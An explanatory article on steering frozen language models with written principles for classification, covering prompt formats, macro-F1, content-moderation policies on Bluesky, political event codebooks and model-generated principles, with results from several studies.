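# Steering frozen language models with written principles: how principle-based prompting works and when it helps

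## What it means to steer a model by its prompt

Principle-based prompting is a way to get a language model to sort texts into categories. Someone writes principles that state what separates one category from another, for instance what makes a tweet ironic or what counts as a threat on a social media platform. The principles go into the prompt, the text a model receives as input, along with the text that needs a label. The model itself does not change. Political scientists use such prompts to label speeches and news articles, and platforms can use them to moderate posts. Platforms call the principles policies, and social scientists call them a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases.

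### The same weights, a different input

A language model computes probabilities. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain it to social scientists as a vastly enlarged logistic regression, the standard statistical model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model takes in a text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). From these it computes a long list of numbers, **h**, that represents patterns in the text, and it converts **h** into a probability for every token that could come next:

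$$P(t \mid \text{input}) = \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)}}, \qquad s(t) = \mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

Here s(t) is the score of token t, the sum runs over every token u in the model's vocabulary, and **w**ₜ is a list of numbers learned for token t during training. These numbers, together with the billions of others used to compute **h**, are the model's weights. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights no longer change. Its user can still change the input, which changes **h** and therefore the probabilities.

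Classification is a special case of this. If a prompt ends with "Is this tweet ironic? Answer yes or no:", the probabilities that matter are those of "yes" and "no" as the next token. *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification* (2024) puts it in one line:

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid \mathrm{Prompt}(x, \mathcal{Y}))$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, x for the text, 𝒴 for the list of possible labels and y for the label the model outputs. Steering by prompt means rewriting Prompt without changing θ. In an invented example, a bare question about a tweet gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.45. Adding two sentences about exaggerated praise might shift these to 0.30 and 0.70, which changes the label from "no" to "yes".

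A program then has to extract the label from the model's output. The simplest way is to search the generated text for one of the label words. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) also describes computing class probabilities from the distribution over the first generated token. This takes more work but gives a score, so a moderator could, for example, remove only posts that score above 0.8.

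All this assumes a model that tries to follow instructions. A model trained only to continue text may well follow a question with more questions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) addressed this by further training a model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets, each rephrased as instructions in ordinary language. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model got any examples, on types of task left out of the extra training. Models with such training are called instruction-tuned, and nearly all work on written principles relies on them. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023) used only instruction-tuned models because other models need examples in the prompt to pick up the task at all, and in early trials they did poorly when the prompt mixed examples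 with guidelines.

### One tweet, four prompts

Take this tweet: "Four-hour delay and they gave us a voucher for one biscuit. Truly the golden age of travel." The four prompts below are illustrations, and no experiment used them.

Zero-shot prompting gives the task and the category names, with no examples:

> Does the tweet contain irony? Answer yes or no.
> Tweet: Four-hour delay and they gave us a voucher for one biscuit. Truly the golden age of travel.

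Few-shot prompting adds labelled examples, known as demonstrations:

> Does the final tweet contain irony? Answer yes or no.
> Tweet: Train was on time and I even got a seat. (no)
> Tweet: So glad the printer chose today to find itself. (yes)
> Tweet: Four-hour delay and they gave us a voucher for one biscuit. Truly the golden age of travel.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks for reasoning before the answer:

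> Does the tweet contain irony? Answer yes or no.
> Tweet: Four-hour delay and they gave us a voucher for one biscuit. Truly the golden age of travel.
> Let's think step by step.

Principle-based prompting states what separates the categories:

> Does the tweet contain irony? Answer yes or no.
> An ironic tweet implies something other than its literal wording, often through praise that does not fit the facts it reports. A tweet that complains openly is not ironic, however angry it is.
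> Tweet: Four-hour delay and they gave us a voucher for one biscuit. Truly the golden age of travel.

The weights are identical in all four cases, but the prompts differ in the information they carry about irony. The zero-shot prompt carries only the word itself, so the model has to rely on its prior concept, the understanding of irony it already has from training. The chain-of-thought prompt adds no information about irony. It gives the model room to write out intermediate steps, but their content has to come from the weights or the tweet. Demonstrations carry information implicitly, and two examples are compatible with many ideas of what irony is. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which popularised the few-shot format, typically used between 10 and 100 examples. A principle states explicitly what separates ironic tweets from the rest, and it applies to every tweet in the task.

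In *Don't Just Demo, Teach Me the Principles*, Wei, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) had language models draft principles for detecting irony, then tested prompts containing them on 784 tweets. One set of principles notes that ironic statements often use "exaggerated, insincere or inappropriate language". They call the bare question "vanilla" prompting, and they count both it and prompting with principles as zero-shot because neither includes demonstrations. They also compare their method with stepback prompting, in which the model has to produce its own principles before it answers.

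Rewording a prompt can sometimes change the labels a lot, even when the new wording is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment with several such rewordings of one prompt. Restructuring the clauses moved the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings, while swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found the same kind of sensitivity and concludes that researchers should treat a prompt as a measuring instrument that needs calibration. Adding principles to a prompt also changes its wording, so a small gain from comparing a single pair of prompts, one with principles and one without, could come from the wording rather than the principles.

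Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested all 64 combinations of six optional prompt components on seven open models, using texts from 14 political science studies. Explicit classification rules were associated with the largest rise in agreement with human coders, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A request to reason step by step was associated with a rise of about 0.006. Both effects are small on average, perhaps partly because many texts leave little room for steering. For most of the models, the 64 prompts produced different labels mainly on texts that had also divided the human coders. With GPT-OSS-20B, on the studies where human coders were more consistent, a disagreement index that runs from 0 (all prompts give the same label) to 0.5 (an even split) averaged 0.04 on texts where the humans agreed and 0.17 where they did not. Obvious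 cases tend to get the same label whatever the prompt, and if this holds generally, principles matter mostly for texts at the border between categories.

### Measuring whether the labels are right

Accuracy, the share of texts that get the correct label, is misleading when one category is rare, and in moderation, posts that break the rules are usually very rare. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, checked them by hand against the platform's rules, and found that only 2.7% broke them. A classifier that approved every post would therefore be right 97.3% of the time.

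Researchers get around this by scoring each category separately. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out the usual definitions. For a category i,

$$P_i = \frac{\text{texts correctly labelled } i}{\text{all texts labelled } i} \qquad R_i = \frac{\text{texts correctly labelled } i}{\text{all texts that truly are } i}$$

P is precision and R is recall. Precision falls with every false alarm and recall with every miss. Bluesky's own moderation system shows how far apart they can lie: on the random posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. It raised no false alarms and missed most of the violations. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all n categories, with each category counting equally:

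$$F1_i = \frac{2 P_i R_i}{P_i + R_i} \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F1_i$$

Suppose 10 of 100 posts break the rules and a classifier labels all 100 "allowed". Its accuracy is 0.90. For "allowed", precision is 90/100 and recall is 90/90, so F1 is 0.947. For "violation", recall is 0/10 and precision is 0/0, because the classifier never used that label. By convention, 0/0 counts as 0 here, so F1 is also 0. Macro-F1 is (0.947 + 0)/2, or about 0.47.

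Compare a second classifier that catches 6 of the 10 violations and wrongly flags 8 harmless posts:

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, allowed | F1, violation | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Catches 6, wrongly flags 8 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The useless classifier has the higher accuracy, but macro-F1 ranks the other one higher, as most moderators would. This also means that a macro-F1 near 0.47 on a lopsided two-category task is a poor score, even though it may look halfway to success.

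Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name macro-F1. Some researchers average the F1 scores, as above. Others average precision and recall over the categories first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Both formulas give the same result in the example of the 100 passed posts, but their results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores. The same classifier can also get a different macro-F1 on a dataset with a different mix of texts, because precision depends on how common the other categories are. Comparisons between prompts are therefore safest on the same test set.

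### Why people want to do it this way

The alternative is to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces two models built to apply whatever policy a developer supplies, describes the usual procedure. People collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them according to a written policy, and train a classifier on the result. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so it has to infer it from similarities among the examples. A prompt gives the model the policy directly, which matters most where no examples exist yet. One of OpenAI's cases is a video game forum that wants to detect posts about cheating, a category for which a ready-made training set would be hard to find.

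Researchers who steer a model by its prompt do not need a training set, but they still need some labelled texts to check the output. Fang and colleagues advise keeping a set of carefully labelled texts only for this check, out of the prompt and any training data. This test set can be much smaller than a training set.

Another advantage is that people can read and edit the rules. A moderator who thinks a rule is too strict can find the sentence and change it, which nobody can do with a model's billion weights. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt* that reading a prompt shows what its writer meant, but the model may apply it differently. The only way to find out is to compare the model's decisions with human ones.

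Putting the policy in the prompt also lets a platform revise it quickly, because the change takes effect on the next post. For a model trained on labelled data, the old labels no longer match the revised policy, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the old data is often impractical. According to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), collecting data, labelling it and retraining a system that handles video, images and text typically takes several weeks.

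The drawback is that the text affects the model only while it is in the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) notes that the gains "disappear when the context tokens are gone". The model retains nothing of a rule from earlier calls, so every call has to include the rule, and the model has to process it again. This is no burden when the rule is two sentences about irony, but real policies are longer. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words for Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta. The slowdown can still be bearable. In their tests, the open model gemma4 handled about 61 posts a minute with only the label descriptions in the prompt and about 49 with the full Bluesky policy. Models also use the relevant information less reliably as inputs grow, according to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its remedy is to convert the text into a small set of added weights, which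 is no longer prompting.

The value of steering a model with principles depends first on whether they raise accuracy, in the broad sense that macro-F1 captures, above what the same model achieves with a bare question, a few demonstrations or a request to reason. It also depends on whether the model follows the principles, which a good score alone can't show. A model with a sound prior concept of irony could ignore a sound principle about irony and still label most tweets correctly. The difference shows only in cases where the principle and the prior concept give different labels. Suppose a forum decides to allow mock insults between friends. If the model's prior concept of abuse includes mock insults, the model may keep flagging them even with the new rule in its prompt, and a test set without such posts would not reveal the problem.

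## Principles written by hand, and which parts of them help

Most rule documents contain category names, definitions, reasons, detailed rules and exceptions, such as allowing mock insults between friends under a broader rule about abuse. Sometimes they also include worked examples. All of these parts take time to write, and some help more than others.

### The parts of a rule document

Bluesky's moderation policy has most of these parts. Majumdar and colleagues split its 3,014 words according to whether they state what to moderate, why, or how:

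| Part | Words | Rules | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label descriptions (what) | 242 | 11 | A name and a one-sentence definition for each label |
| Rationale (why) | 1,574 | 88 | Four principles, with guidelines and protected kinds of speech |
| Details (how) | 1,198 | 78 | What falls under each label, and exceptions |

The label "rude" draws on all three. Its description covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". The rationale has no specific rule about rudeness, but one of its four principles is to respect others, which rules out harassment and bullying. The details add two exceptions, one for harsh criticism that has some substance and one for crude language that vents exasperation or excitement without attacking anyone. "This bloody printer has jammed again" (an invented example) arguably fits the description of "rude" but falls under the second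 exception.

For other labels, the details mostly specify what to include. The list for "graphic media" has severe wounds, autopsy photographs and extreme nosebleeds. It also has dead bodies in caskets, which many people would not consider graphic.

Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues reconstructed the "how" part of its policy. They had the model Claude Sonnet write policy points from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. For labels that people assign, such as "rude", they added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. Bluesky's moderators may work from something different. The "how" part makes up 40% of the Bluesky policy and 81% of Meta's.

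The Bluesky policy has no worked examples, but many codebooks in social science do. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, took three codebooks from political science and rearranged them into a fixed format. Their entry for "riot", from a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, goes roughly like this:

- **Label:** RIOT
- **Definition:** a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent.
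- **Clarification:** neither group can be a state force.
- **Negative clarification:** students fighting the police are a "violent political demonstration", not a riot.
- **Positive example:** a clash between two student organisations that left five people with bullet wounds.
- **Negative example:** a mob that beat police officers after a raid on a gambling den.

A mob beating police officers is a riot in everyday English but not in this codebook, so a model that relies on the everyday meaning will mislabel it. Halterman and Keith distinguish between a background concept, the broad idea that people share, and the precise version that a project sets down in its codebook. One background concept can have several precise versions. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or a cause as protests, while CAMEO, a widely used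 scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A model that works only from the word "protest" will give both projects the same labels, and at least one of them will get the wrong data.

### Why detail makes models flag less

To test which parts of a policy matter, Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images, divided into four groups of 1,000. The first group is the random sample in which 2.7% of posts broke the rules. The second contains posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels. The third contains the unlabelled posts most similar to those in the second, and the fourth contains posts from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts that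 Bluesky had labelled to be unsafe, compared with 34.6% of the similar unlabelled posts and none of the organisations' posts.

They then tested ten open-weight models that take images as well as text, plus two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model received the label descriptions alone, the descriptions with the rationale, the descriptions with the details, or all three.

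On the random posts, the details raised F1 for every model, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. The rationale helped less, with the most benefit for the Qwen models, and it did not reduce flagging by Gemma 3 and Mistral. Some models flagged slightly more posts with the complete policy than with the descriptions and details alone. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, F1 was high with any version of the prompt, so extra text could not raise it much.

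A longer list of rules probably leads to fewer flags because a one-sentence description is broad. Almost any swearing could count as "crude language", and a model given only that description will flag a lot of it. When the researchers labelled the posts by hand, they had agreed to treat strong language without a target as safe, and the exceptions in the detailed rules make roughly the same distinction. Lists of what to include could also reduce flagging, if a model treats anything not listed as permitted, but the study did not test exceptions and inclusions separately.

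Some evidence suggests that the exceptions matter. Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition of "rude" and Qwen3.5 more often quoted the exceptions. The models produced these quotations after deciding, so the quotations may be justifications rather than causes. Still, they suggest that two models given the same policy can base their decisions on different parts of it. Two of the researchers also judged which model had made the better decision in these cases, and they agreed only 40% of the time.

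The drop in flagging came from a small number of posts. Across the four prompts, Gemma 4 made the same safe-or-unsafe decision on 95% of the random posts and Qwen3.5 on 96%. But because so few posts break the rules, a few changed decisions have a large effect on F1. Suppose that 27 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and a model catches 18 of them but also flags 50 harmless ones. Its precision is 18/68, or 0.26, its recall is 18/27, or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.38. If more detailed rules remove 25 of the 50 false alarms, only 25 of the 1,000 decisions change, but precision rises to 18/43, or 0.42, and F1 to 0.51.

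With the complete policy in the prompt, the scores for unsafe posts in the random sample were:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's 0.60 is nearly three times Bluesky's 0.22, but the written policy accounts for only part of that gap, because most of the models also beat Bluesky's system with shorter prompts. For several labels, Bluesky's system applies fixed thresholds to Hive's image scores (0.96 or above for self-harm, for example), so a post just below a threshold gets no label. It also balances missed violations against false alarms differently. Nearly half of Gemini's flags were false alarms, and a platform that deletes posts automatically might prefer a system that misses more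 violations but never deletes a harmless post. The sample is also small, with about 27 violations, so one extra catch changes recall by almost 4 percentage points. Still, the result shows that a general model with a written policy can find many violations that a working moderation system misses.

Much of the policy may not help. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen3.5 never quoted 47.5%. When they quoted the rationale, they quoted mostly from a few rules under two of the four principles. This is unsurprising because the rationale also has rules on ban evasion, copyright and fake engagement, and a single post rarely shows whether someone has broken those.

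### When the name already says enough

Political event coding has many more categories than moderation, which is mostly a choice between safe and unsafe, and its categories are more alike. Given a news report and two actors, the coder has to decide what the first actor did to the second. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models (7 to 9 billion weights) on 1,033 such cases. Their codebook, PLOVER, groups its 15 categories into four broader ones (verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict), and groups those into cooperation and conflict.

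One of the rules in PLOVER concerns whether an action has happened yet. The researchers illustrate it with the Algerian human rights activist Salaheddine Sidhoum, who went on hunger strike in protest against abuses by the security forces. They took a news report of the strike and made up two variants:

| Event | Two categories | Four categories | Fifteen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| He announces a hunger strike | Conflict | Verbal conflict | THREATEN |
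| He stages a hunger strike | Conflict | Material conflict | PROTEST |
| He ends it after negotiations | Cooperation | Material cooperation | YIELD |

All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", and a model that matches words to category names would probably choose PROTEST each time. The codebook treats an announced protest as a threat, because nothing has happened yet. It counts ending a protest as giving way to the other side, and therefore as cooperation. A reader can follow this logic after seeing the rule but would have trouble guessing it from the category names.

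He and colleagues compared three prompts. One had only the category names. A compact codebook added short definitions and the four broader groups. An enriched codebook also had worked examples and rules for categories that coders often confuse. One such rule is that peacekeepers sent to help count as AID and not as MOBILIZE, the category for military moves short of force. Another separates promised aid, which is AGREE, from aid that has arrived. The average macro-F1 over the four models was:

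| Prompt | Two categories | Four categories | Fifteen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Compact codebook | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

On the fifteen-way task, the exact averages were 0.457, 0.574 and 0.633. All four models improved at both steps, although Qwen2.5's gain from the enriched codebook was so small that it could be due to chance. On the two-way task, the average rose only from 0.893 to 0.914. More than half of that rise came from Gemma 2, and Mistral got slightly worse.

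All three scores come from the same answers. The models chose among the 15 categories, and the researchers then grouped the answers into four and into two. If a model confuses THREATEN with PROTEST, it gets the fifteen-way label wrong and the two-way label right, since both are conflict. The definitions hardly affect the two-way score because most of the mistakes they prevent are between similar categories on the same side of the two-way split. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked Gemma 2 for the broader categories directly. The compact codebook raised its score from 0.905 to 0.940 with two categories and from 0.643 to 0.784 with four.

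The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, though. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) compares two kinds of task from experimental economics. The model either decides whether a chat message contains a promise or estimates how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows. Economists call the latter level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Unlike "promise", which is an ordinary word, "level 2" means little without the theory.

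Replacing one-line category descriptions with the full codebook text, minus its worked examples, greatly increased GPT-5.4's agreement with human coders on strategy messages but made no significant difference on promise messages. Agreement rose from 47.4% to 81.3% on one set of strategy messages and from 49.6% to 81.0% on another. On promise messages, it went from 73.2% to 74.2%.

Agreement on promises rose from 74% to 88.2% when Çelebi and Penczynski added the codebook's 21 worked examples. The name alone had been enough for a rough classification, and adding definitions had not made it more precise. Perhaps the coders distinguished promises from empty talk in a way that is easier to convey with examples than with definitions.

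Legal text fits the pattern better. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had three small models look for five kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. For each kind, the prompts included 7 to 28 reasons for unfairness written by legal experts. Removing these reasons lowered macro-F1 by 0.11 to 0.26, leaving scores of 0.37 to 0.46. A classifier that called every clause in this dataset fair would score roughly 0.49. To score as low as 0.37, a model must wrongly flag around four in ten fair clauses or more. As in moderation, the written criteria seem to have helped largely by reducing false alarms.

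Ruggeri and colleagues ran the same test on sexist comments, a category with a much more familiar name. Removing the guidelines lowered Phi-3's score by only 0.03 and Llama 3.1's by 0.08, but it lowered Mistral's by 0.16, about as much as on the contracts. So models seem to differ in how much they can infer from a category's name. People also seem to need the written criteria less when a case is obvious. In a separate study by the same researchers, annotators who sorted sentences into subjective and objective reported that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

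Written criteria help most when the categories are very similar or when their boundaries rest on a convention that nobody could guess. These conditions often occur together, but either can be enough. In moderation, for example, "rude" is an everyday word and the choice is mostly two-way, but the details helped because each platform decides how much swearing to tolerate.

### Separating the parts

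He and colleagues enriched the codebook with examples, boundary rules and guidance about timing all at once, so their results cannot show which of these helped. The models scored 0.588 when given only the passages that a search program judged relevant to each news report, and 0.633 when given the complete enriched codebook, so the seemingly irrelevant entries may have been useful too. For example, knowing what THREATEN covers probably helps a model choose PROTEST.

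Çelebi and Penczynski did vary the parts separately. Their codebooks for the strategy tasks have three parts: instructions that define each level, an account of the theory, and a description of the game the players were in. They used the instructions either in full or as one line, and each of the other two parts at four lengths, from complete to absent, which gave 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 prompts for each task.

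The full instructions mattered most. With only one line of instructions, the theory helped considerably, while the description of the game helped a little or did harm. The description became useful once the theory was also in the prompt, presumably because the model could connect the theory to the players' conversation. With the full instructions, the two larger models gained little from either. This suggests that someone with limited time should write out the boundaries of each category before the background. The result also matches ModerationBench, where the details helped more than the rationale.

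The two smaller models in the study, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen 3.5 9B, did best with full instructions and only a short background. Too much text seems to make them perform worse. Lengthening the codebooks by 50% to 275% with relevant explanation did not significantly change GPT-5.4's accuracy, and adding the same amount of irrelevant text did not hurt it either. A codebook that still contained payment instructions for the human coders worked about as well as a clean one. Once a codebook has enough detail for a large model, adding more explanation does not help.

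Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook on violence in Pakistan and measured how well Mistral-7B did without them. With the full codebook, the model scored 0.53 on weighted F1, which counts common categories more heavily than rare ones, and removing parts generally lowered the score. But when only the label and the definition were left, removing the definition raised it. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that short definitions helped all four of their models.

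One possible explanation is that the two kinds of definition differ. The compact codebook of He and colleagues contains some boundary rules, such as counting a demand made through a demonstration as PROTEST, not REQUEST. Halterman and Keith's format puts such rules under the clarifications, and the definition is usually a single sentence that may add little to a name like "assassination". If so, the useful part of a definition is whatever separates the category from its neighbours. The finding could also mean that the model was ignoring the definitions, the reading Halterman and Keith lean towards.

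How the codebook was arranged also made a difference in their study. On protests in the United States, two small models scored 0.61 and 0.65 with their format, up from 0.48 and 0.51 with the original codebook. On party manifestos, which have 142 categories, the format made no clear difference, and no version scored above 0.21. These categories are as fine-grained as any in this field, so written criteria ought to help most here, but the codebook was still far from enough for models of this size.

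### A system with the rules built in

ZSP Tree, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024, had the best score in the event coding study. It reached 0.824 on the fifteen-way task, 0.19 above the average for the enriched codebook and 0.11 above the best single prompted model, Gemma 2. It uses the same PLOVER codebook as the prompted models and, like them, needs no labelled events for training, but it applies the rules differently.

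Its designers turned the codebook into short statements with slots for the two actors, such as "[S] threatened [T]". A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scores each statement against the news report. One report says that Indonesian students "said they would stage mass demonstrations" to demand reforms from President Suharto's government. Under the codebook's rule about announced protests, the correct label is THREATEN. If the system just picks the highest-scoring statement, it chooses REQUEST instead, because the students are demanding something.

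The tree reaches the right answer in three steps. First it scores statements in the past tense and keeps the best candidates, here REQUEST and PROTEST. Then it splits these into past and future versions, and a future protest becomes THREATEN. Finally it applies a rule to choose between the remaining categories, which selects THREATEN.

The timing rule is thus a fixed step in a program and runs for every report, whereas a model may not apply the same rule when it is one sentence among many in a prompt. He and colleagues found signs of this unreliability when they reversed the order of the entries in the enriched codebook and 21% of the answers changed. The 0.19 gap suggests that the codebook contained more usable information than the four models extracted from it, so better wording alone may not have closed the gap.

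However, somebody had to write the tree's statements and decision steps by hand for this one codebook, and a project with different categories would have to write new ones, whereas changing a prompt takes minutes. The comparison by He and colleagues also includes only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Larger models might come closer to the tree, since they made better use of long instructions in Çelebi and Penczynski's tests.

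## Generating principles from a handful of examples

Writing principles by hand takes time and requires knowing where each category ends. Wei and colleagues had language models write them instead. They borrowed the idea from workplaces, where experts who have studied many cases write a standard operating procedure for less experienced people to follow. Several models draft principles from a few example texts, the drafts become one final set, and a cheaper model classifies new texts with that set in its prompt.

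### From 36 drafts to one set

The drafting prompt for irony begins with the task, which is to find principles or important features that separate ironic statements from the rest. A few example tweets follow, then instructions to analyse each tweet, decide whether it is ironic, and extract principles from the analysis. The researchers keep only the principles.

Six models wrote candidate sets of principles: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B, FLAN-UL2 and FLAN-T5-XXL. Each worked from 4, 8 and 16 randomly drawn examples, once with the correct labels and once without, for a total of 36 sets per task.

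Wei and colleagues tried three ways of reducing 36 sets of principles to one. In ranking, models ordered the candidates by helpfulness, and the set with the most votes won. The two FLAN models were excluded because 36 sets do not fit into the 512 or 2,048 tokens they accept. Each of the other four models ranked the list in two random orders, to offset any effect of order, and did so both with and without two example texts, for 16 rankings in all. In consolidation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received all the candidates and was instructed to write a single set that kept the most important points and avoided repetition. The third method, a control, was to pick one of the 36 sets at random.

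The final set of principles goes into the classification prompt between the task description and the text to be classified. Only FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and FLAN-UL2 (19.5 billion) were used as classifiers, to save money. Many of the draft principles therefore came from models much stronger than the ones applying them.

Anyone repeating the experiment will find mistakes in the published prompts. The consolidation prompt for irony requests principles for identifying emotions, and the one for emotions ends with a request for principles about irony. Some of the ranking prompts request a top ten, but the method description has a top five. These could be copying errors in the appendix, or the models may have received the prompts in this form.

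The finished set of principles for irony is short. It lists exaggerated or insincere language, sarcasm, understatement and rhetorical questions as signs of irony, along with emoticons and punctuation that show a statement is not meant at face value. Under these principles, direct, literal statements are not ironic. Most of this could come from a dictionary, unlike PLOVER's rule about announced protests.

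The set for emotions reads more like notes on a sample. It is mostly in the past tense ("Anger statements tended to express resentment"). It gives a paragraph of traits for anger, joy, optimism and sadness, then lists contrasts such as goals versus regrets. It describes joyful statements as mentioning fun activities and not criticising others. That may have been true of the examples, but it isn't true of all joyful statements, since a football fan who gloats over a rival's defeat is both joyful and critical.

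### Why this might work

Principles may help because they leave out irrelevant detail. A tweet about a delayed train, labelled for irony, also contains information about trains, and the model has to work out which part matters. This is harder with longer examples. In *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions*, Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues (2026) looked for passages in transcripts of sales calls that were about, for instance, a customer's goals or how the customer's company makes decisions. The passages average roughly 275 words, so 100 examples contain about 27,500 words of mostly irrelevant conversation. They had a model turn between 10 and 100 examples into either a prose description of the task or two lists of criteria, one for signs that the concept is present and one for signs that it is absent. This cut the number of tokens by 99%, and on some measures the classifier did better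 than with the examples themselves.

Wei and colleagues also expect pooling several views to help. A small sample can easily be unrepresentative. Suppose the four emotions are equally common and a model gets four random tweets. The chance that all four emotions appear is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. It rises to 62% with eight tweets and 96% with sixteen. A model that has seen no sad tweets has to write its principle for sadness from general knowledge. Consolidation can fill such a gap from another draft, while ranking leaves any gaps in the winning draft.

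Generating the principles takes 37 model calls, 36 for the drafts and one to consolidate them, whether the task has 784 tweets or a million. Stepback prompting needs an extra call for every tweet. Wei and colleagues also think that one shared set of principles should make decisions more consistent from text to text. This is plausible, but their only metric was macro-F1, which doesn't measure consistency.

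### What the examples contribute

Wei and colleagues found that labelling the examples usually led to better principles, but FLAN-T5-XXL did better on irony, and on one of two product datasets, with principles drafted from unlabelled texts. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 8 or 16 did not reliably help.

This makes more sense if the models mostly write down a concept they already have than if they learn the category from the examples. Without labels, the model has to judge which tweets are ironic, so its principles can only describe its prior concept of irony. With labels, it could in theory detect where the dataset's concept differs from its own, but four tweets are unlikely to reveal much.

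In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) had GPT-4o write hypotheses about what distinguishes a category, with and without 30 labelled examples, and then used each hypothesis to classify new cases. The five tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, unhealthy comments and pneumonia on chest X-rays. Half the cases in each dataset were positive, so guessing would score 50%. The best hypotheses averaged 68.56% accuracy when GPT-4o had seen examples and 68.62% when it had seen none. In three of the tasks, nine people compared hypotheses in pairs and slightly preferred the ones written without examples.

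Liu and colleagues even swapped the labels, so that unfunny posts were presented as funny and vice versa. If the model took its hypotheses from the examples, accuracy should have fallen sharply. But it mostly changed by less than 3 percentage points, and the largest drop, on hotel reviews, was about 4.5. GPT-4o seems to have ignored examples that contradicted what it had learned in training.

These categories all appear many times in a model's training data. An online shop's private product category is different, because a model can't work out from general knowledge what the shop has decided to put there. Examples should matter more for such categories, but a handful of them is also least likely to cover the rules there.

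There is clearer evidence that results depend on which model writes the principles than that they depend on the examples. Wei and colleagues compared the consolidated principles with principles that FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2 wrote for themselves. The consolidated ones led to better classification on every dataset, except on irony with 16 examples. They credit both the stronger writers and the consolidation, but the comparison changed both at once. A randomly chosen draft did almost as well on average as the consolidated set, so most of the benefit probably comes from having a capable model write the principles, and the other five models may not be needed.

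### Generated and human principles

Two of the datasets, PC1 and PC2, contain product descriptions from an e-commerce website, and the task is to decide whether a product belongs to a certain class. Experts had already written principles for the people who label these products, so Wei and colleagues could compare them with the generated ones. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, in percentage points, over a prompt without principles:

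| Dataset | Classifier | Human principles | Generated, ranking | Generated, consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | FLAN-T5-XXL | 3.98 | 3.71 | 1.43 |
| PC1 | FLAN-UL2 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| PC2 | FLAN-T5-XXL | 14.89 | 13.84 | 16.21 |
| PC2 | FLAN-UL2 | 13.26 | 18.69 | 19.37 |

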